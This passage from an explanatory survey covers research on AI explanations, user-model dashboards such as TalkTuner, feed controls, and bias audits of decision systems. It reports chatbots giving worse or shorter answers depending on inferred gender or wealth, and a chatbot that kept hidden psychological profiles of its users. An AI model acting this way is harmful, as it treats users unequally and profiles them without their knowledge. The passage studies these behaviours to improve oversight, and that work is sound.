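| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final decisions right | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Explanations made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Of the four groups with explanations, only the one with the button chat was significantly better than the advice-only group at accepting correct advice, but all four were much worse at holding on to a correct answer. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups and stayed below the AI's 70%.

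The GPT-4 chat did the most harm. People who used it gave up a correct answer in about nine out of ten cases where the AI was wrong, significantly more often than dashboard users did. They also did worse than every other group with explanations on an objective test that compared the three features they considered most important with the SHAP ranking, although they spent almost twice as long on the study as the dashboard users. He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth, because people feel they have understood an explanation that reads well. They added this group after registering their plans for the rest of the study, so its results need confirmation.

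The abstract says chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the paper's statistical tests don't support this. People with the button chat gave slightly higher ratings, but none of the differences from the dashboard was significant. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists the study among early evidence that chat improves objective understanding and trust.

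### Chat against written guidance

Chat might help only because it puts explanations into words, in which case a page of text would help just as much. Kruschel and colleagues tested this with 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions. Everyone used a glass-box model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, and everyone saw its curves. Half could ask a language model about the charts, while the other half had a fixed set of written questions and answers on the same topics.

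The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds. In a practice round, participants predicted rentals for 16 cases and learned the true figure each time. They then made predictions for new cases without help and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

| | Chat | Written guidance | Model alone or guessing |
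|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 | 121 |
| Right about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Right about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% |

Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, and no difference between the groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this, which is too confident for such a small preliminary study. Their figures for how well people understood the model are compatible with chat being anywhere from about 9 percentage points worse to about 15 points better. They also report that people made only modest use of the help they had. Since no group went without help, people may have outperformed the model because they practised with the right answers, as in the feedback experiments described earlier, or because they used common sense about cycling in the wind.

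Even so, a bank can check a page of written guidance once, whereas a chat may give each officer a different answer or explain the wrong applicant's case by mistake. So far, chat hasn't been clearly better than written guidance, as it would have to be to justify the extra risk.

A language model can also write the explanatory text in advance. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol seven charts, including a SHAP plot, a LIME chart and a heatmap of a circuit board, with background on each. The model wrote a short explanation of what each chart was, how to read it and what it meant in practice. In August 2026, 128 people saw every chart both with and without the text and rated two statements from 1 to 5.

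| | Chart only | Chart and text |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Ratings for understanding rose for all seven charts, and people who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older language model gave similar results. So the text reliably makes people feel they understand more, but Truss and colleagues didn't test whether they did. Participants spent only about 5% longer on a chart when it came with several paragraphs of text, a difference that could be due to chance, so many may have skimmed the text.

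The rise in trust is harder to interpret because the researchers instructed the language model not only to explain each chart but also to present it as support for human decisions and mention any known improvements in accuracy. The text for the circuit board therefore stated that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Trust and felt understanding rose most for this chart and one other. Readers may have trusted the prediction more because they had just read that the method works, whether or not they could read the heatmap.

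## Displays that show people how a feed or chatbot sees them

Social media feeds and chatbots adapt to each user based on guesses about that person, such as their age or the topics they like. Users rarely see these guesses, but some displays now show them and let users correct them while using the system. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, gets an explanation only after the bank has decided.

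### Posts that Facebook left out

An early display showed only that a feed was selective. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) invited 40 Facebook users to compare their News Feed with everything their friends had posted. Social Science Space dates the study to 2013.

The researchers' first questions included whether a public post by an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear in the participant's feed. Of the 40 participants, 25 (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered posts. These participants thought they missed some posts because they scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely.

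Participants then used FeedVis, a program that had collected up to a week of their friends' posts. Its first screen put all the posts in one column and those that Facebook had shown in another, so the hidden posts left visible gaps. The second grouped friends by how often Facebook showed their posts: rarely (up to 10%), about half the time, or nearly always (at least 90%). On the other two screens, participants could move friends between these groups and say which of ten shown and ten hidden posts they would have treated differently. FeedVis recorded these choices but didn't change their real feeds.

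Many participants were angry at first. Eleven of those who hadn't known about the filter discovered they had been wrong about friends whose posts never appeared. Some had thought these friends never posted, or that the friends were hiding posts from them on purpose. But by the end of the session, 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter, because much of what it hid didn't interest them, such as birthday messages between other people.

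Participants who knew their feed was filtered used Facebook an average of 27 times a day, compared with 7 for the rest, but they hadn't been members noticeably longer and didn't have noticeably more friends. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. Facebook showed page managers how many people each post reached, and participants said these figures had made them suspect a filter.

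Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered an email about what they had done since. Twenty-one said they had tried to influence what they saw. Thirteen had begun using the feed's settings, mostly to sort posts by date, and ten had changed how they dealt with friends, for example by liking more posts or fewer. Three used Facebook less, including one who had stopped altogether. Satisfaction with the feed was the same or higher for 24 people and lower for six. (The paper gives the share who changed their behaviour as 83%, but it also counts nine people who reported no change, which would make it 70%.)

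These are participants' own reports, and the study had no comparison group that hadn't seen FeedVis. Eslami and colleagues found that people felt more in control afterwards, but nobody checked whether liking a friend's posts brought more of them into the feed. FeedVis showed what Facebook had left out but not why, so participants acted on their own theories. The 62.5% figure also dates from before Facebook's owner, Meta, let people edit a list of their supposed interests.

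### Your Algorithm

Instagram, which Meta owns, has a list of topics called Your Algorithm. The system first fills in the topics from what a person does in the app, and the person can then change them, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Instagram began testing the list on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, then added it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June.

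Facebook's own version gained a chatbot prompt in October 2026 that lets people add or remove interests in ordinary language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Meta's engineers published an explainer on the Facebook version in November, and Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a topic someone adds gets extra weight for a limited period. Instagram's version may work differently, since the explainer concerns Facebook. Facebook had described a similar boost in 2022, when it said that a "Show more" button would temporarily raise the ranking score of a post and others like it (Thurrott, 2022, *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*).

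When Instagram's tool for personalising its algorithm reached the main feed, users still couldn't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow, according to the headline of Bell (2026), *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that tests later that month added new features and ways to open the tool, but again left out some of users' biggest requests.

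Meta's apps offer some of the missing controls elsewhere. Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings updated in March 2026, includes a chronological feed of followed accounts and a feed of chosen favourites. People can also hide posts that contain certain words, pause suggested posts for 30 days, or limit political content. But someone who wants more posts from friends and fewer from strangers has to combine several of these settings or switch to another feed, and an edited topic list doesn't show them that they need to.

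### The user model and the system model

Chatbots seldom come with even a topic list. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that advanced AI systems should have dashboards, as other complicated machines do. They wrote the essay after widely reported unpleasant conversations with chatbots. It is openly speculative and starts from the hypothesis that neural networks contain readable representations of parts of the world. If so, they suggested, the most important ones to show on a dashboard would often be the system's representations of the user (the user model) and of itself (the system model).

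Chen and colleagues, a team that included both essayists, built TalkTuner, a display of a chatbot's user model, and tested it with people. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta that is now several generations old. TalkTuner reads the chatbot's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status (roughly, wealth and social position) from the network's internal numbers. The team chose this over asking the chatbot directly because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer.

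### How a linear probe reads a guess

Chen and colleagues read the guesses with linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each internal number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here x is the list of internal numbers at one layer of the network (5,120 numbers in LLaMa2Chat), and θ is the probe's list of weights. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. Suppose the layer had only two numbers, 1 and 2, and the probe for "female" had weights 0.6 and 0.8. The sum would be 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, which σ converts to 0.90, so the display would show "female, 90%".

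To find the weights, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They had no suitable data from real people, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, such as a man or someone over 64. GPT-4 then judged whether the users came across as intended. It agreed with the label in 88% of the conversations written for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but couldn't judge education reliably. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

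Each probe separates one group from the rest, such as adolescents from all other ages. The program adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and applies the probe to the model's internal numbers at the end of that sentence. On the fifth of the conversations that the researchers kept out of training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. These figures are slightly too high because they come from whichever layer did best on those same conversations.

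The unfinished sentence prompts the chatbot to guess, and the chatbot might not otherwise have made a guess when it answered. A second set of probes makes this less likely. Chen and colleagues trained these probes on the internal numbers at the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence, and they were still right 91% to 96% of the time. Accuracy also tended to rise in deeper layers, which suggests that the probes weren't just picking up words from the conversation.

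TalkTuner predicted the traits of real people less accurately than those of characters written by a language model. The language model may rely on stereotypes when it writes as "a female user", which would make its characters easier to classify. When 19 people used TalkTuner, its predictions of their age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average after six turns of conversation. Across all turns, the predictions were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check TalkTuner's predictions of it.

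### How the display changes the guess

At the start of a conversation, every attribute on the TalkTuner screen reads "unknown". As the user types, the display shows the most likely group for each attribute with a percentage. The user can click an arrow to fix an attribute at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

The program makes this change by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to the internal numbers:

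x → x + N · v

In the small example, the direction v is the probe's weights, 0.6 and 0.8. With N = −4, the internal numbers change from 1 and 2 to −1.4 and −1.2. The weighted sum falls from 2.2 to −1.8, and the reading for "female" falls from 90% to 14%. The chatbot then continues from the changed numbers, although the user's words are the same.

TalkTuner takes its directions from the second set of probes, which were trained without the added sentence, and applies them with a strength of 8 in ten of the network's layers until the answer is complete. Chen and colleagues tested this with 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They produced two answers to each question with opposite settings, such as adolescent and older adult, and asked GPT-4 which answer belonged to which setting. GPT-4 was right for 117 of the 120 questions, compared with about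 60 expected from guessing. With directions from the probes used for the display, it was right for 105.

Some of the changes affected the content of the chatbot's answers as well as their tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

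### What 19 people did with TalkTuner

Participants asked for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, a chatbot with the display for another, and one with both the display and the controls for the third.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, often by changing a setting to see what would happen. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. The researchers hadn't expected a bias of this kind. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A fourth participant, a woman, also got better answers that way and was sad that she had to give the wrong gender to get them.

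The comparisons are informal, since a chatbot that picks its words partly at random can give a shorter answer the second time even if its guess about the user hasn't changed. (The researchers removed this randomness in their test with 120 questions.) The comparisons are still useful leads, because people noticed differences they could not have seen from one answer.

Trust rose for some participants and fell for others. Ten linked their trust to whether the chatbot's guesses about them were right, and several trusted it less after seeing it stereotype them. Trust that varies in this way is closer to appropriate trust than a general rise would be, but a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them bad travel advice.

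Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (an average of 6.11 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.00). Five said clicking a button was simpler than describing themselves in a long prompt. But five felt uncomfortable about the chatbot's guesses, and seven worried about privacy, in some cases because companies might use the guesses for advertising. One pointed out that having to mark oneself as poor could be unpleasant. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and all 19 used the display in only one session, so their enthusiasm may not carry over to other people or to daily use.

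### Later displays

In *Dashboards for AI*, two years after their first essay, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) added the system's model of the world to their proposal as a third element. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that such a dashboard could also warn users when safety-related internal features become active.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) addresses the system model with a web page for people who design their own chatbot companions without technical training. Before they release a chatbot, the page uses directions in the network's internal numbers to predict its traits, such as warmth or a tendency to flatter users. These predictions are easier to check than a guess about a person's class, because the designer can talk to the finished chatbot and compare.

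*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) examined how people react when they learn how a chatbot works only after using it. Participants chatted with a chatbot called Day for a month and then had a 40-minute interview. They first reviewed their own conversations, then compared them with other people's, and finally saw how Day worked, including the psychological profile it had kept of them. When comparing conversations, participants often noticed that Day matched each user's tone and depth. As with FeedVis, people could see a pattern in the system's behaviour once they had something to compare it with.

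### Three claims a display can make

When a man asks a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, sees "female, 90%" on its dashboard and gets suggestions for dresses, he is likely to draw three conclusions at once, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system has inferred this about you | The display matches what the system stores or computes, including for real people |
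| This inference caused the output | The output would have been different without the inference, with everything else the same |
| Changing the inference will change the output | Outputs with the edit differ from outputs in matching cases without it |

A chatbot can infer a user's gender without that inference affecting its answer. If a man writes that he wants something to go with his new heels, the chatbot might suggest dresses whatever it has inferred about his gender. Changing the inference can also change the answer even if the original guess played no part, because a strong enough push towards "male" might produce suits anyway. On a feed, editing a list of inferences may not change an output that one of them caused, if the ranking program still uses the viewing history behind that inference.

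TalkTuner has good evidence that its display shows what the chatbot guesses about a user, although its probes were trained on imaginary users. The guess itself may be wrong. One male participant, who hadn't mentioned his gender, got suggestions for dresses while the display showed him as female, so the display apparently matched the chatbot's mistaken guess.

The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The test with opposite settings shows that the guess can affect answers, but not that it shaped a given answer in an ordinary conversation, where the guess may be weaker than a push of strength 8. Researchers could check by cancelling the guess, so that gender is neutral, and seeing whether the dresses disappear from the answer. Even then, the cause might be unclear, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they only assumed the network represents the four attributes independently. If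 lowering the setting for socioeconomic status also lowers the one for education, either could have changed the answer.

The third claim is TalkTuner's strongest, because the answers changed when the researchers changed the guess. But they chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on the user, and a language model judged the answers. The result of 117 out of 120 therefore doesn't show how often a click would change the answers to everyday questions, many of which have the same answer for everyone.

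The evidence about Your Algorithm is mostly Meta's own description. The list plausibly comes from a person's activity, and outsiders could check this by opening test accounts, watching only cycling videos on some of them and seeing whether "cycling" appears in the list. This would show that the list follows behaviour, but not that the ranking program uses the list or that "cycling" is why a certain video appeared, since the video may also be popular or come from an account that a friend likes. Only Meta can rerun the same feed at the same moment without that one interest.

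To test the third claim from outside the platform, researchers would need pairs of accounts with the same history, and would remove a topic from one account in each pair, chosen at random. Suppose cycling makes up 12 of every 100 posts on all the accounts at first and falls to 6 on the edited ones. If it also falls to 8 on the unedited accounts because a big race has ended, the edit accounts for only 2 of the 6 posts that disappeared. For an added topic, the test would have to run longer than the period in which, according to Meta, Facebook gives the topic extra weight. Watching the new posts during that period gives the ranking program more evidence of interest in the topic, while the feed of someone who ignores them may return to its earlier mix. Researchers could also use the data access they are entitled to under EU law, if platforms provide it.

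### Control without much explanation

A list of topics explains very little about how a feed ranks posts. Eslami and colleagues cite a report that Facebook was already using close to 100,000 factors, and Meta (2022) wrote of "thousands of signals". If a feed puts one cycling video first and another three hundredth, the topic "cycling" can't explain the difference, because it applies to both. Someone who has read their list may still feel they know how the feed works, much as people felt they understood the default-risk model from a table of its features.

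But people can benefit from a control without understanding the ranking, just as users could find the worst-treated group without understanding FairAware's measures. Someone tired of diet videos needs them to stop and has little use for the ranking formula. Eslami and colleagues doubt that teaching people about so many factors would be meaningful, and suggest predictable feedback and ways to adjust the feed instead. Your Algorithm offers part of this.

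This defence works only if the control does what it appears to do and people can tell that it does. TalkTuner meets these conditions more easily because the new answer appears straight away and the user can compare it with the old one. A feed changes from hour to hour anyway, so people may think an edit caused a change that would have happened without it, or abandon an edit that worked. Meta could use FeedVis's two-column layout to show the feed with and without the edit side by side.

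Topics may also be the wrong thing to offer. When participants in the FeedVis study rearranged their feeds, they moved 43% of their friends to a different group but only 17% of the posts. They cared more about who posted than about what the posts contained. Facebook in 2013 mainly showed posts from friends and followed pages, so these figures may not apply to a feed full of recommended videos. But the request that Instagram's topic list couldn't meet in June 2026 was also about whose posts people see.

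## Oversight of decision systems in use

Editing a list of topics changes only one person's feed. Correcting a fault for everyone takes oversight, in which someone has to notice the fault, find its cause, have the authority to act, act, and check that the fault is gone. A good display can improve one of these steps, but the fault remains if another step fails.

### The chain at the bank

The bank in an earlier example refused 40% of the women and 20% of the men who applied with an income of $30,000, because its model set a higher minimum income for people who had taken a career break. Suppose the bank's records show that people who have taken a break repay as reliably as anyone else, so the higher minimum is a mistake.

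| Link | What has to happen | What the dashboard contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone sees the refusal rates of 40% and 20% | Both rates, if an analyst has set up the comparison |
| Find the cause | Someone traces the gap to career breaks | Charts and what-if tests that suggest where to look |
| Have authority | The finding reaches a person who may change the model | Nothing |
| Act | The bank changes the model and reviews past refusals | Nothing |
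| Check | Someone measures the refusal rates again | The new rates, if the dashboard uses the new model |

In the FairAware study, 42 of 70 people named the worst-treated group, but the task did not extend to getting the problem fixed. A loan officer who notices that a group is treated worse can at most override individual refusals, because senior staff set the rules. Suppose a better display raises the share of faults that officers notice from 40% to 80%, but only one report in ten reaches someone who can change the model. The bank can then correct at most 8% of its faults, up from 4%. If it kept the old display but made sure that every report reached the right person, it could correct up to 40%.

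The final check has to measure refusal rates, because the importance chart can be misleading. Suppose the bank removes career breaks from the model and retrains it. The new model may give more weight to length of employment, which is short for anyone who has just returned from a break. An analyst who looks only at the chart would see that career breaks had disappeared and think the problem was solved, even if the refusal rate for women had fallen only from 40% to 38%.

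### Cues that nobody suspects

A table of refusal rates shows gaps only between the groups someone chose to compare. Analysts hope explanations will also expose faults nobody has thought of, such as a model's reliance on an irrelevant cue. In one well-known success, the explanation method LIME showed that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations still help a reader who doesn't know which cue to look for.

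The researchers planted the cues. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, so that a model for estimating bone age learned to connect the tag with that age group. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on its cue, the researchers added the cue to images the model had placed in other classes and counted how often it switched to the class linked with the cue. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and sound if it switched less than 10%.

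Heatmaps could confirm a suspicion that a model relied on the tag. When the X-ray contained the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps resembled an ideal one highlighting only the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 for the four methods tested. But the heatmaps of sound models also highlighted the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, although those models ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and scores above 0.75 as high. Someone who saw only the heatmap could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

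X-rays without the tag had nothing suspicious to highlight. Three of the four methods produced rather different heatmaps for the faulty and the sound model, but a hospital with only the faulty model has nothing to compare its heatmaps with.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Some participants got a warning about possible irrelevant cues. The median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

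| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations were more doubtful about the faulty model than people who saw only its predictions. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, so they hadn't rejected the model. Only people who were warned and saw scores for named concepts rejected it. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on something the user has defined in advance, such as stripes, so they work best for someone who already has a suspicion. Small differences in the table may be noise, since people who were warned but saw no explanation preferred the faulty model to the sound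 one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and its subtitle suggests that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. It proposes scoring different kinds of explanation on this task by comparing explanations from models with and without the fault, as Adebayo and colleagues did. This is a sensible way to rank methods in a laboratory, but it is less useful to a bank, which would use the sound model if it had one.

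Doctors' results with heatmaps are similarly modest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant. These averages over all the scans don't test oversight, which would require giving doctors a model with a consistent bias and counting how many noticed it.

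Someone who suspects that a model relies on a particular input, such as the code of the branch that took a loan application, can test this without a heatmap by changing only that input and running the model again. Thinking to check the branch code is harder, and talking to staff who handle the applications may help more with that than another chart.

### From a bad figure to its cause

Software can help by searching for groups that nobody has specified in advance. A model may treat women and young people well on average but treat young women badly, so combinations of features need checking too, and there are too many to check by hand. Two sexes, four age bands and five regions give 89 groups, counting those defined by only one or two of the features. Ten features with five values each give more than 60 million.

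*FairVis* (2019) presents a dashboard for finding biases that affect particular groups. Users can define groups from what they know about the subject, look at groups the program suggests, and find others similar to one they have chosen. Linked charts show an overview of all the groups and the details of any one. The paper demonstrates the dashboard on two real data sets, one for predicting income and one for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, and reports biases in both. This demonstration by the tool's designers shows that it can reveal such biases, but doesn't measure how often auditors would find them or how many false leads they would follow.

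*Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) describes FairVis as a tool for practitioners who already understand where bias might emerge in their models. Adebayo and colleagues similarly found that explanations helped most when people knew what to look for. FairVis reduces the need for this knowledge by suggesting groups, but someone still has to decide which of them deserve attention.

Finding a group with many errors is only part of finding the cause. Suppose the search shows that a bank's loan model makes many errors for self-employed women under 35. The training data may contain too few of them, so the bank needs more cases. Their recorded incomes may be wrong because the form asks for a monthly salary, so the bank needs a better form. Or the model may treat a gap between contracts as unemployment, so it needs a different feature. All three problems could produce the same error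 rate. To tell them apart, the analyst has to read individual files, talk to the staff who collected the data, and retrain the model with one thing changed at a time.

Many companies use fairness toolkits for part of this work. These software packages, often free, help developers assess and reduce unfairness in a model. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Singh and colleagues (2022) report what they describe as the first in-depth study of how people in industry use them. They listened to practitioners think aloud while working with toolkits, then ran an anonymous survey to see how widely the findings applied. They recommend that future toolkits do more to help people put fairness in context, communicate about it and work on it with colleagues. For example, an analyst who has computed an impact ratio of 0.75 still has to explain to a product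 manager or a lawyer what it means for this product, and persuade them that it justifies a change.

A common worry is that a toolkit turns this judgement into a checklist. If the screen turns green at 0.8, an analyst under time pressure may adjust the model until the ratio reaches 0.81 and stop there, although the ratio doesn't show whether career breaks are a fair reason to refuse someone. A checklist also helps, because people working through it compute figures they might otherwise skip. The danger is greatest when a green result ends the discussion, which can happen when an outside party checks only whether a company has completed the list.

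### Screeners who could overrule a score

People who work with a model are often allowed to disregard its output but not to change the model. In child-welfare screening in the United States, for example, screeners decide whether to investigate when a teacher or neighbour reports possible abuse. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The model used 461 features, such as parents' ages and earlier reports, and gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of removal from home within two years.

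The researchers first watched three teams review real past reports with only the score to help them. The teams tended to ignore the score when it differed from their judgement. One team wished it knew how the model had arrived at the score, and said it didn't understand what the score meant well enough to use it properly.

Zytek and colleagues designed five displays in response. The screeners wanted to use one of them, a table of how much each feature had raised or lowered the score, for making decisions. They saw another, a page for trying out changes, as a tool for supervisors. Two more displays were a ranking of features for the whole model and charts of how children with each score had fared. The screeners thought these held too much information for a discussion that lasts five to ten minutes, but could be useful for training. The last display showed a set of similar past cases. The screeners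 feared that these cases would bias them, so the researchers left the display out of the later tests, although county officials thought it could help them investigate unusual scores afterwards.

Thirteen screeners then used the remaining displays on seven cases with real descriptions but artificial data. They called the table of contributions helpful in 91.8% of their case reviews, the charts of past outcomes in 20.5% and the page for trying out changes in 16.4%. Nobody chose the ranking of features. If the county designed its dashboard from these ratings alone, it would keep the display that explains one child's score and drop those that supervisors could use to examine the model.

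The screeners did notice faults, and their trust fell when information was inconsistent or the model left out something important they knew about the case. They could decide the case differently, since the county held them, not the model, responsible for the decision. But if the model ignores a grandmother who looks after the child every day, overruling one score doesn't fix the omission in the next. To get it corrected, the county would need a form for reporting it, someone to read the forms and an agreement with the model's developers about what happens next. The AI Act will require that overseers of high-risk systems can override or stop them, which covers individual decisions more clearly than corrections to the model.

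Checking whether a repair worked is difficult here because the outcome data are incomplete. Child-protection agencies received 4.3 million reports in 2018. They investigated 56% of them, leaving about 1.9 million uninvestigated, and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the investigations. An agency can therefore count its needless investigations fairly well, but it may never learn about abuse it missed unless someone reports the child again.

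The study took place in a simulation, and the screeners judged for themselves whether Sibyl was helpful. It doesn't show whether Sibyl improved real decisions, and it couldn't show whether anyone used Sibyl to get the model corrected.

### New York's published audit tables

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. Employers must also notify candidates. The city set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

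The tables in these audits report impact ratios, as FairAware does, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all candidates. The usual warning level of 0.8 comes from US regulators, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, and the law doesn't require it to find the cause or change the tool. The law covers the noticing step of the chain and leaves the other steps to job seekers, lawyers and federal regulators.

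For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for audit reports and notices to candidates. The search and a follow-up email to employers yielded 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The students often found nothing within the 30 minutes allowed, after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages.

These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider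 who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8, but employers with bad results have a strong reason not to publish them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

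### What the tables leave out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the published tables, gives a less favourable picture. It covers every audit that could be found up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the low share in *Null Compliance*, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and a single one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%. The later collection is also larger.

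Missing data makes many of the ratios uncertain. Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Some people's data was missing in 83% of the audits, and several audits had far more applicants with missing data than with complete data. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has a applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x applicants have missing data, the group's true selection rate SR must satisfy

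s / (a + x) ≤ SR ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

if all the missing applicants belong to that group. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the published impact ratio for women is 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.21. The published 0.9 could therefore hide a clear disadvantage or a clear advantage.

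If all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but this worst case is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages show that a ratio above 0.8 often can't rule out bias, but neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

Some tables had little to do with the tools' real effects. The law lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough data from actual hiring, and one such audit used scores that a program had generated at random. Another audit based only on test data came with a dashboard that could rate results green, yellow or red, and it rated every result green. A different auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even though its audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The last two are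 the clearest examples of the checklist problem, because a green rating or the word "passed" discourages readers from asking what the auditor measured.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers and several kinds of job. Suppose a tool advances 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants for office jobs, and 40% of white and 60% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs. If 100 people from each group apply for each kind of job, the overall rate is 50% for both groups and the impact ratio is 1.0, but within each kind of job the disadvantaged group's ratio is 0.67. This may be how a tool steers people into different work without failing an audit. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on Stanford research that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

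Readers can't easily fill these gaps. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which jobs the tool was used for, and some employers replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same web address. That makes it almost impossible for an outsider to compare a tool before and after a correction, which requires both tables and some assurance that they describe the same tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how they get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Two careful auditors could therefore publish different tables for the same tool.

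### Who checked the audits

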